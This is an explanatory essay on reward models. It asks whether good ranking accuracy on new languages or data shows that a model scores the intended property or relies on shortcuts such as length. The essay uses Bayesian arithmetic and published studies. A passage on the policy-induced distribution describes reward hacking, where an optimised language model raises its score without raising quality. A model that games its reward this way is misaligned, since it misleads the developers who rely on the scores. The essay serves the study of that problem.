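# Is out-of-distribution transfer good evidence that a reward model tracks the intended property?

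## Reward models, what they are meant to measure, and what they may measure instead

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The number is meant to measure a property of the response that the developers care about, such as helpfulness, correctness or compliance with an instruction. Developers use these scores to train AI assistants and to pick the best of several drafts, because human judges could not keep up with the volume of text. The training data cover only some languages, subjects and levels of difficulty, so developers often test a finished reward model on a kind of data it wasn't trained on. If it still scores the better response higher, many people take this as a sign that it has learned the property itself.

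In one such check, Hong, Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on about 86,000 English examples and tested them on Spanish ones (*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, 2024). The models gave the better Spanish response the higher score 79.3% and 78.1% of the time, averaged over four categories of task. Models trained on a Spanish translation of the same data did so 75.0% and 75.5% of the time.

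Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reuse Your Rewards* that a good English answer generally remains good in Spanish translation, so a model that can judge one should be able to judge the other if it understands both languages. The same reasoning applies to features that have little to do with quality, such as length. The Spanish test pairs were translated from English, so where the better English response was also longer, its Spanish version was very likely longer too, and a score that depended on length alone would have transferred equally well. The accuracy figures show that the English-trained models rank these Spanish pairs fairly well. How much they reveal about the basis for those rankings is harder to determine, and depends first on how a reward model learns.

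### Learning from comparisons

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, plus a label for the response that a person (or sometimes another model) chose. The usual design, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it, starts from a pretrained language model, removes the output layer that would predict the next word and puts in its place a layer that returns one score. Training then fits the scores to the labels through the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

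P(y1 preferred to y2) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

Here x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are the two responses, and r is the score. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability. A score gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to 100%.

Suppose the first response scores 2.0 and the second 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a person will choose the first response 82% of the time. The penalty for each training pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.20 if the person chose the first response and 1.70 if they chose the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores in the opposite direction, and much harder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes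 this procedure as "logistic regression on reward differences".

Developers commonly grade a reward model by its *ranking accuracy*, the share of response pairs in which it scores the better response higher. Random guessing gives 50%.

### Why many scores fit the same comparisons

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have given the same 82%. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that shifting every score by an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the fit. Such a shift is mostly harmless, because it never changes which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher.

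In an idealised setting where people choose exactly as the formula assumes, unlimited comparisons leave little other freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what such comparisons can reveal in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes from this that comparisons covering every possible case determine which behaviour is best. Real data sets contain tens of thousands of pairs, or at most some millions, out of a vastly larger number of possible ones, so the serious ambiguity lies in the pairs that nobody compared.

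A small artificial example makes this visible. Let c be 1 if a response is correct and 0 if it is not, and let l be its length in hundreds of words. Consider the scores

r = 2λc + (1 − λ)l

where λ is some number from 0 to 1. With λ = 1 the score depends on correctness alone, with λ = 0 on length alone, and anything between is a mixture. Now suppose that in every training pair the correct response is also 200 words longer. The gap is 2λ + 2(1 − λ), which equals 2 whatever λ may be. Every score in the family predicts the human choice with the same probability of 88%, and more pairs of this kind, however many, will not separate them.

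Trained reward models differ in much the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using the same data and varying only the random seeds. On summarization, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on data like their training data, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the highest score to different summaries more than half the time.

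*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". The preference data had evidently not settled this question, and the top-scoring answer depended on what each language model had learned in pretraining.

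### Property, correlate and shortcut

The *intended property* is what the developers want the score to measure. A *correlate* is another feature that goes along with the intended property in some data. For example, confident tone is a correlate of correctness in data where people who know the answer tend to state it firmly. A *shortcut* is a rule the model has learned that relies on a correlate instead of the intended property. Data can contain a correlate even if the model hasn't learned a shortcut based on it. Length may go along with quality in a data set, for instance, while a particular reward model makes little use of length.

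Training labels do little to discourage shortcuts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a label records which response in a pair won but not which of its qualities made it win, so the model relies on statistical patterns across similar pairs. Length is the best-documented of these patterns. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used three data sets to compare reward models with the rule of always choosing the longer response.

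| Data set | Accuracy of "choose the longer" | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers, human labels) | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical answers, labels from upvotes) | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (dialogue, machine-made labels) | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The crude rule does only slightly better than chance, but the learned scores correlate closely with length within sets of eight responses to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues also found that when a reward model was confidently wrong about a training pair, it had scored the longer response higher in the overwhelming majority of cases. The models beat the crude rule on all three data sets, so they had learned something besides length. A mixture like the one in the artificial example, with λ between 0 and 1, therefore describes them better than a pure shortcut does.

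Whether length counts as a mere correlate depends on what the developers want. A longer answer may be more informative, in which case some reward for length is appropriate. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by holding correctness fixed. It defines a score as length-biased if a change in length alone changes how often a correct answer beats an incorrect one. Using school mathematics problems, the paper compares a short correct answer and a padded correct answer, averaging 171 and 477 words, with the same incorrect answer. An older reward model favoured the padded version. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised it. A shortcut can therefore favour either longer or shorter answers, and removing one may introduce its opposite.

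Reward models may also measure features other than length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time. To add jargon, for example, they rewrote a plain sentence on exercise and blood pressure to include the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis". Across the five features, the exaggeration had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12 on average) and a moderate positive one with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

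### Three changes of data

Changing the data may or may not reveal a shortcut. An *environment* is one source or condition of data, such as English web questions or Spanish medical questions. Some statistical relations stay fixed between environments and others change.

An ordinary shift introduces a new language, subject or level of difficulty. *Out-of-distribution transfer* means good accuracy on a kind of data absent from the reward model's training. Nobody has controlled how correctness relates to length in the new data, so the relation may weaken or stay the same. If correct responses in the artificial example are still 200 words longer in the new language, the gap is still 2 for every λ, and all the scores transfer perfectly, including the one that measures only length.

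A *conflict test* is a set of pairs built so that the intended property and a named correlate favour opposite responses. If the correct response is now 200 words shorter, the gap becomes 2λ − 2(1 − λ) = 4λ − 2, so the ranking is right only if λ exceeds one half.

The benchmark RM-Bench contains a test of this type. It uses correct and incorrect responses that a language model rewrote in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with visible formatting. A correct response in any style can be paired with an incorrect one in any style. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model on a widely used preference data set and measured its accuracy on these pairs. Accuracy was 87.6% where the correct response had the richer style, 70.6% where the styles matched, and 42.4%, worse than guessing, where the incorrect response had the richer style. The overall average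 of 66.9% obscures this spread. Wang and colleagues stress that surface cues do predict the chosen response in the training data, so the model had fitted its data as it was trained to do.

Both kinds of test so far use a *fixed test set*, a collection of responses chosen in advance and not produced by a system optimised against the reward model under test. The remaining change of data comes from using the reward model itself. Once a language model is optimised for the reward model's score, the responses to be judged are no longer a neutral sample. The distribution of these responses is called the *policy-induced distribution* ("policy" is the usual word for the language model in this role).

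The simplest way to use a score as a target is *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes which responses reach the user but leaves the language model unchanged.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers usually include a penalty for moving away from the original model, so training maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A larger β makes the penalty stronger. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the known solution, in which the ideal model multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the total to 1. With β = 1, if two responses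 were equally probable originally and one scores 2 points higher, it ends up about 7 times as probable as the other. Doubling all the scores would make it about 55 times as probable without changing any ranking. Two reward models with identical ranking accuracy on every possible test can therefore produce different language models.

### Two senses of "tracks"

Saying that a reward model tracks correctness may mean that it ranks typical responses correctly on the data seen so far, including data from new environments. It may also mean that its scores stay accurate when something searches for high scores, even though the responses the search finds can be very atypical.

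In the artificial example, a score with λ = 0.9 depends mostly on correctness. It ranks every pair correctly when the correct response is longer, when the lengths match, and in the conflict test, where the lengths differ by 200 words. But each extra hundred words adds 0.1 to the score, while correctness adds only 1.8, so a wrong answer that is more than 1,800 words longer than a correct one will score higher. Ordinary test sets may not include such a pair, but training a language model to maximize the score would reward it for producing such an answer. Real reward models do not add points for length so mechanically, but the arithmetic shows how a small reliance on a correlate can go undetected in one setting and determine which response scores higher in another.

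Rare errors have the same effect. Suppose one response in a hundred has a defect that the reward model scores as excellent. Only about 2% of randomly drawn test pairs would contain such a response, so the defect could lower ranking accuracy by at most about two points. In best-of-n sampling with n = 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one draft has the defect, and that draft is then likely to win. *Exploitation*, also known as reward hacking, is the general term for raising the reward model's score without raising the intended property, or while lowering it.

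Researchers can measure the second sense only if they have an independent standard for the property. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as that standard, trained much smaller reward models on its judgements, and tracked the large model's score as they optimised harder against the small ones. Accuracy on a fixed test set, in any language, directly measures the first sense. Extending the conclusion to the second sense requires a further assumption about which rule the reward model has learned.

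## How much a passed transfer test should change one's mind

Suppose a reward model trained on English comparisons passes a test in Spanish by reaching a ranking accuracy fixed in advance, say 70%. The model might be scoring the intended property (hypothesis T), relying on a shortcut (S), or doing some of both (M), like the scores with λ between 0 and 1 in the artificial example. The pass supports T only to the extent that it was more likely under T than under S and M.

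Bayes' theorem makes this exact. For T and S, it reads

P(T | pass) / P(S | pass) = [P(pass | T) / P(pass | S)] × [P(T) / P(S)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds of T against S after the test, and the last factor is the odds before it. The factor between them is the *likelihood ratio*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) explains that evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio. If a reward model that tracks a shortcut was as likely to pass as one that tracks the intended property, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however high the accuracy.

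The starting odds also matter. The encyclopedia gives the example of an HIV test that is positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. A positive result raises the probability of infection to 69% for a patient whose risk group has an infection rate of 10%, but only to 2% if the rate is 0.1%. Likewise, anyone who knows that a training set contains a strong correlate should start with a lower probability for T and will need stronger evidence to become confident in it.

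### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The reward model is initially equally likely to score the intended property (T) or a shortcut (S), and the transfer test is a Spanish translation of an English test. A model that scores the intended property passes with probability 0.9 rather than 1, because it may process Spanish poorly. A model that uses a shortcut still passes with probability 0.8, because translation preserves many of the features that correlate with the property. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so a pass raises the probability of T from 0.50 to 0.53.

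In a conflict test, the correct response is the one without the correlate. If the model passes with probability 0.85 under T and 0.05 under S, the likelihood ratio is 17, and a pass raises the probability of T from 0.50 to 0.94.

Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction since the 1950s. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two requirements for a set of measurements. Measurements of the same quality should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and should do so more strongly than measurements of different qualities do (discriminant validity). A transfer test mostly checks the first requirement, while a conflict test comes closer to checking the second because it separates two qualities that usually occur together.

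### Why mixtures matter most

Suppose that all three hypotheses start at one third, and that a mixture (M) passes the transfer test with probability 0.9 and the conflict test with probability 0.7. A pass on the transfer test alone leaves T and M at 0.35 each and S at 0.31. If the two results are independent given each hypothesis, the probability of passing both tests under a hypothesis is the product of the probabilities of passing each one.

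| Hypothesis | Passes transfer test | Passes conflict test | Passes both | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (intended property) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.765 | 0.53 |
| M (mixture) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.630 | 0.44 |
| S (shortcut) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.03 |

Passing both tests nearly rules out the pure shortcut but leaves T only slightly more probable than M. The transfer test contributed nothing to that difference, and more tests like it would not either. The conflict test favours T over M by a ratio of only 1.21. At that rate, a model would have to pass 16 independent conflict tests before the probability of T reached 0.95, even with M as the only alternative. Making the conflict more extreme helps more than repeating the test, because a large enough difference in length exposes even a mixture that depends mostly on correctness.

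Mixtures are also the most plausible rival before the test. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that the longer response is preferred in 56–63% of pairs across open preference data sets. That makes length useful to a model but leaves it much else to learn. Their own reward model was evidently a mixture too, since its accuracy fell as style increasingly conflicted with correctness.

The proportions of such a mixture can change with little effect on overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues retrained the model on the same pairs with different weights. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where style opposed correctness and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style favoured it. The overall average barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. Judged only by their averages, the two models would seem nearly equal, although they would reward quite different behaviour in a language model trained against them.

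### What a transfer test can eliminate

The example so far treats S as a single hypothesis, which understates the value of transfer tests, because some shortcuts depend on the data they came from. A reward model might favour particular English words that happened to be common in the better training responses, and that rule would be of little use in Spanish. Other shortcuts, such as a preference for length, do transfer.

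Suppose an English-bound shortcut, a portable shortcut and T each start with a probability of one third, and would pass the Spanish test with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. After a pass, T rises to 0.50, the portable shortcut rises to 0.44 and the English-bound shortcut falls to 0.06. T's gain is the best argument for treating transfer as evidence. But almost all of that gain comes from nearly ruling out the English-bound shortcut, and the odds of T against the portable shortcut move only from 1:1 to 9:8.

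How much a pass should change one's mind therefore depends on which shortcuts were plausible beforehand. A person who began with 0.33 for T, 0.60 for the English-bound shortcut and 0.07 for the portable one would end with 0.72 for T. Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about what the model has learned if one expects shortcuts to be quirks of a particular data set and the other expects them to be features like length and tone.

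In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, the philosopher Schupbach argues that a new way of detecting a result adds support when it can rule out an explanation that earlier ways did not. Schupbach illustrates this with the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains of *Clarkia pulchella* moving in water and at first attributed the movement to their unusual size and shape. Brown ruled out that explanation when he found that pollen from other plants moved too. The movement could still have come from a vital force in living matter, which no further species of pollen could have ruled out. Brown ruled it out by showing that powdered minerals also moved. A first test in Spanish is like Brown's second species of pollen. It can rule out explanations specific to the English data, but a conflict test is needed to rule out those that apply in both languages.

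### Twenty translations of one test

Developers often test a reward model in many languages. If a pass in one language has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, and the results are independent given each hypothesis, then twenty passes have a combined ratio of 1.125 to the power of 20, or about 10.5, which would raise T from 0.50 to 0.91. Under the shortcut hypothesis the results clearly aren't independent, because a length rule that passes in one language will probably pass in all of them. In the extreme case, where a model either passes in all twenty languages or fails in all twenty, the combined ratio is still 1.125 and T rises only to 0.53.

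Varying the material doesn't by itself solve this problem. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish evidence that rests on different materials, assumptions or theories from evidence that is probabilistically independent, and argue that the first kind of independence is not enough. Twenty languages are very different materials, but the pairs in all of them come from the same English pairs.

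Actual multilingual scores show this dependence. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) created *M-RewardBench* by translating an English benchmark for reward models into 23 languages. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model asked to pick the better response in each pair, scored between 81.9% (Persian) and 85.2% (French). Across all the models in the study, the English score and the average over the other languages had a correlation of 0.92, so the English results predicted the multilingual ones fairly well. But every model judged some pairs differently in different languages, so the translations did add some information.

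*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to measure the overlap. The benchmark MGSM has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each. For an Anthropic language model, the standard error of the average score was 0.86 percentage points when all 2,500 questions were treated as independent. When Miller grouped the translations of each problem, it was 1.62 points, 1.88 times as large. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so ten translations of a problem carried about as much information as 2.8 separate problems.

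The *design effect*, a measure from survey statistics that *GYROval* (2026) recommends for language model evaluations, indicates how much information extra translations would add. It is the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average, and it equals 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. Miller's figures imply a ρ of about 0.28. At that level, twenty translations of a problem would provide as much information as about 3.2 separate problems, and even an unlimited number would provide less than 3.6 problems' worth.

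This correction affects only how precisely we know the average. With enough unrelated Spanish questions, we could measure a reward model's accuracy to a tenth of a point, and the result might still be just as likely under S as under T.

### Comparing with a baseline

The worked example assumed that a shortcut would pass the transfer test with probability 0.8. For a specific shortcut, one can estimate this probability by applying the shortcut to the test data. Suppose the pass mark is 70% and the rule "choose the longer response" scores 75% on the Spanish pairs. A reward model that relies only on length would then almost certainly pass, so a pass is no evidence against that shortcut. If the rule scores 52% instead, such a model would almost certainly fail, so a pass nearly rules it out.

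For example, in the preference data used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), ranking responses by length alone is about 58% accurate. A reward model that scored 60% on these data would beat random guessing by ten points but the length rule by only about two.

Simple baselines can do well on tests that look demanding. TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions, and its current version gives one true and one false answer to each. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that ignores the question and uses only six surface features of an answer, including its length and how many negations and hedging words it contains. It told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Without the negation count, which helps because the right answer to a question about a myth often denies something, accuracy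 fell to 62.5%. A reward model with 70% accuracy on this benchmark would have shown little beyond what those six features can do.

But a strong baseline does not always rely on a shortcut. Namjoo and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a language model, again without the questions, reached 83% on the same benchmark. They attribute such results largely to world knowledge, because a well-informed reader can often recognise a false statement without seeing the question. They also warn about tests with unequal numbers of right and wrong items. On two of the other benchmarks they examined, their classifier had high accuracy, but always giving the more common verdict would have done about as well.

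Success is more informative when simple baselines do poorly. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), probes (simple classifiers) predict human choices from a language model's internal activity. Rules based on reply length and on the overall size of the internal signals reached only 51.8% to 52.9%, and the best probe beat the strongest combination of them by 8.6 percentage points. Length alone cannot explain this result, but the probe may still use length together with other features, so the comparison is much stronger evidence against S than against M.

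The right baseline may also be less obvious than length. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, used the rule of choosing the response to which the original language model assigned higher probability as text. Their reward model's choices matched this rule on 70% of the test examples and matched the correct answers on only 66%.

### When a model fails

In the worked example, a model fails the translated test with probability 0.1 under T and 0.2 under S. A failure therefore lowers the probability of T from 0.50 to 0.33, while a pass raises it only to 0.53. But a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the property it scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine with the observation that a hypothesis usually yields predictions only together with background assumptions. Here the assumption is that the model can process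 the new material well enough to apply whatever rule it has learned.

In the study by Gureja and colleagues, one reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.8% on the Spanish translation of a benchmark and 64.0% on the Hebrew translation. The model could have learned a rule that works poorly in Hebrew, but a weak grasp of Hebrew would explain the gap just as well.

Doubts about the model's ability also change how to interpret a pass. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the model understands the new language, and that a model that scores correctness cannot pass without understanding it. The probability of a pass under T then falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The probability under a length shortcut stays at 0.8, because measuring length doesn't require understanding the language. A pass would therefore *lower* the probability of T from 0.50 to 0.36, so good rankings in a language the model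 may not understand are a reason to suspect the shortcut.

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to separate lack of ability from a wrong target. They call it *elicitation*:

elicitation = accuracy on the new data after training on the source data / accuracy on the new data after training on the new data

The denominator of elicitation estimates what the model can do in the new domain when trained directly on the task there. Suppose an English-trained reward model scores 60% in some language. If training in that language raises its score only to 63%, elicitation is 60/63, or 0.95, and the model probably lacks the ability to judge the pairs. If training raises it to 90%, elicitation is 60/90, or 0.67, and the model could have judged the pairs but did not learn to do so from English.

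The ratio has several weak points, some of which Clymer and colleagues point out. Training on the new data may create a new ability. After such training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 99% of some hard ordering puzzles, and they suspect that it had acquired special machinery for them. This inflates the denominator, so that a lack of ability looks like a wrong target. They tried to limit the effect by training on at most 650 examples. The new data may also contain their own correlates, which a model trained on them can exploit. Where Clymer and colleagues knew of such correlates, they measured the denominator on a version of the data without them.

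The denominator can also be too low. In the Spanish experiment described earlier, Hong and colleagues got better results from training on English data than on the Spanish translation, which puts the ratio between 1.03 and 1.06. Training on the Spanish data evidently didn't produce the best performance the models were capable of.

A reward model that guesses at random is still right 50% of the time, so if the denominator is 95%, its elicitation is 0.53 even though nothing has transferred. Clymer and colleagues therefore also report *differential elicitation*, which subtracts the accuracy of the more-probable-text rule from the numerator before dividing. This measure counts only the accuracy that training added to that baseline.

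We can't tell from either figure which rule a reward model used to succeed. If the better response is longer in both the English and the Spanish data, a reward model that learned to prefer length from English can do as well in Spanish as one that learned the same preference from Spanish. The English-trained model's elicitation will then be close to 1.

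## Shortcuts that fail on new data and shortcuts that survive

The idea of a learned shortcut became well known through image recognition, where *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) described it. A standard example is a program that learns to tell cows from camels. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands in a desert, the program can succeed by using the background, but it then fails on a cow on sand. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen et al., 2025) describes such shortcuts as rules that work only within the training data.

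Some shortcuts keep working on data unlike the training data. A program that recognizes cows by the grass behind them would do just as well on photographs from another continent, with other breeds and different light, if the cows there also stood on grass. A test can expose this shortcut only if its photographs break the link between background and animal, however much else has changed. Similarly, a reward model that relies only on length keeps its ranking accuracy wherever the better response is longer as often as before.

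### A planted shortcut

Researchers seldom know in advance which shortcut a reward model might learn, so Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, built a task with a known one. Each question lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the reward model should give its highest score to the odd one out. The categories are desserts, fruits, sauces, vegetables and snacks. A model trained on lists of four fruits and one other item can learn the intended rule, to choose the item unlike the rest, or the shortcut, to choose whatever isn't a fruit. Both rules give the right answer on every training list.

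On lists of four snacks and one other item, the two rules usually give different answers. If the other categories are equally common, the odd item is a fruit in a quarter of the lists, and the "not a fruit" rule excludes the right answer. In the remaining lists none of the five items is a fruit, so the rule amounts to a random choice, which is right 20% of the time. Its expected accuracy is therefore 0.75 × 20%, or 15%, slightly worse than choosing at random on every list.

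Wu and Choudhury tested all 20 combinations of training category and new category. Accuracy averaged 31.8% but varied widely.

| Trained on | Tested on fruits | Tested on vegetables | Tested on desserts | Tested on sauces | Tested on snacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits | – | 64.9% | 26.1% | 25.4% | 9.1% |
| Vegetables | 70.8% | – | 17.4% | 20.2% | 24.7% |

The fruit-trained models did well on vegetables and badly on everything else, and the vegetable-trained models did well only on fruits. Wu and Choudhury say only that the models likely learned "not the source category". A slightly broader rule, "neither fruit nor vegetable", would explain the exceptions, and a language model may well treat the two categories as similar. On lists of four vegetables, a model using that rule would pick the odd item whenever it is a dessert, sauce or snack and guess when it is a fruit, so its expected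 accuracy would be 80%. On lists of four snacks, its expected accuracy would be 10%. The measured accuracies roughly match these figures, but nobody has examined the models' internals to check whether they use this rule.

The result on snacks makes it very hard to believe that the fruit-trained models had learned the idea of an odd one out. Someone who tested them only on vegetables, where their accuracy was more than three times chance, could easily have concluded that they had.

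### Judging answers about a picture without the picture

Li and colleagues studied a shortcut that nobody had planted. Their reward models score answers to questions about an image, so judging whether an answer is right requires the image. A model that can rank the answers without the image must be using some correlate of correctness in the text.

They used three data sets of image questions and captions, which differ mainly in where the worse answers came from. In VLFeedback, the language model GPT-4V compared answers from several models. In POVID, each worse answer is a good answer with false details inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected errors in a model's answers, so the worse answer in each pair is the uncorrected one.

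Removing the images from both training and testing barely lowered accuracy on data of the same kind. It fell from 87.1% to 85.4% on VLFeedback, from 100% to 99.5% on POVID and from 87.0% to 85.5% on RLHF-V. When Li and colleagues removed the images only for testing, reward models trained with images lost just 2.8 points on average. These models had evidently learned to do the task largely from the text, even though they could have learned to use the images.

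The reason is fairly clear in POVID, where the inserted details often had nothing to do with the question, so a model could identify the worse answer by its irrelevant description. When Li and colleagues slightly reworded the two answers in one example, the model with images and the text-only model both ranked them wrongly.

The results change when a model trained on one data set ranks answers from another. This table gives the accuracy of the models that had access to the images.

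| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy is 91.4% on the kind of data a model was trained on and 68.1% on the other data sets. The model trained on POVID ranks its own kind of data perfectly but does worse than guessing on RLHF-V, where the errors are a model's own mistakes rather than inserted errors. The VLFeedback model shows that a single test can mislead. It does better on POVID than on its own data, which suggests excellent transfer, but it loses 18 points on RLHF-V.

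The amount of training data doesn't explain these differences. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from 79,000 to 3,000 training questions, the resulting model still averaged 78.8% on the other two data sets. The POVID model, trained on 16,000 questions, averaged 53.9%. Larger models didn't solve the problem either. Models trained on POVID did poorly on RLHF-V at all three sizes tested, from 2 to 8 billion parameters.

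To connect the losses to the text, Li and colleagues defined *shortcut-failure degradation*. They trained a text-only model on the same data as the full model, then split a new test set into the pairs the text-only model ranked correctly and the pairs it ranked wrongly. The degradation is the full model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. Across the six combinations in the table that involve new data, it ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. Even the VLFeedback model, which scored 89.5% on POVID, was therefore at least 14 points less accurate on the second group than on the first.

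Part of that gap would exist without any shortcut. Some pairs are hard, and two models that start from the same weights and train on the same questions tend to fail on the same ones. Changing the training gives better evidence. When Li and colleagues gave more weight to pairs that the text-only model found difficult, the degradation shrank in all six cases and average accuracy on new data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. Reliance on the text had apparently caused a good part of the degradation.

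### What a reward model applies to unseen pairs

Both experiments so far compare whole data sets. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked at individual pairs, to separate what a reward model stores about its training data from what it applies to pairs it has never seen. They used a quantity called *counterfactual memorisation*:

memorisation of a pair = P(correct) when the pair was in the training data − P(correct) when it was not

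P(correct) is the probability that the reward model gives to the person's actual choice, averaged over several models. Suppose it is 0.95 for models trained on a pair and 0.50 for models that were not. The difference of 0.45 means the models could only get this pair right by memorising it. If the two values are 0.95 and 0.93, the other training pairs were enough to predict the choice, though the models may still have relied on a shortcut such as length.

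Estimating both probabilities requires many models, so Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on 25 different subsets of each data set. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from 5. They kept all of a person's pairs together, so no model was tested on choices by someone whose other choices were in its training data.

PRISM contains about 58,000 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries, and 21 language models wrote the responses. The part of COMMUNITY used here contains about 137,000 pairs from about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States, and one language model wrote all the responses.

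Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's P(correct) from its features and estimated how much each group of features contributed. Larger numbers in the table mean a larger average contribution.

| Feature group | PRISM, trained on | PRISM, unseen | COMMUNITY, trained on | COMMUNITY, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
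| Strength of the person's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Traits of the user | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Length and complexity contributed about twice as much on unseen pairs as on pairs the models had trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues explain this as a general rule with memorised exceptions. The models tended to favour the longer response. When a person had chosen the shorter one, which was sometimes a single word, the models could memorise that exception if the pair was in the training data. On unseen pairs they applied the general rule. Compliance worked similarly. The models readily predicted that people would choose a response that did what the user asked, but they had to memorise the cases in which people preferred a refusal.

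In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote the response mattered most. The reward models never saw the names of the 21 language models, but they could recognise each one's style. The average scores they gave the language models closely followed people's ratings. When people preferred the other response to one from a generally popular model, the reward models' accuracy fell moderately on training pairs and much more on unseen pairs.

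Verhoeven and colleagues call this shortcut an artefact of the data set, because a liking for certain models' styles reveals little about what people want in general. They expect it to hurt accuracy on other data, but they didn't test the reward models there. Within PRISM, the shortcut was almost as strong for new people (0.47 against 0.44), because the same 21 models wrote the responses. It would be useless in COMMUNITY, where both responses in every pair came from the same model.

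The result for user traits is harder to interpret. In COMMUNITY it came mostly from people with no more than secondary education, for whom accuracy on unseen pairs was much lower. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, but almost all of the users in this group had joined in a second recruitment round aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised this trait through the users' prompts and choices. Another possible explanation is that this group, about 14% of users, had different preferences, which the other users' choices did not predict well. Both responses in a pair go to the same user, so a user trait cannot by itself favour one of them.

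The models fitted training pairs more closely when the person had strongly preferred one response, but a strong preference helped much less on unseen pairs. This shows that the models were memorising pairs with strong preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that an ideal reward model would instead generalise to the obvious cases and memorise the close ones.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much reward models normally memorise. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one (65% on PRISM, before falling to 63%). The models had only 1 billion parameters, but a smaller version of the experiment with 3-billion-parameter models led to the same conclusions. The contributions in the table are associations, and nobody has altered the features inside the reward models to confirm that they cause the rankings.

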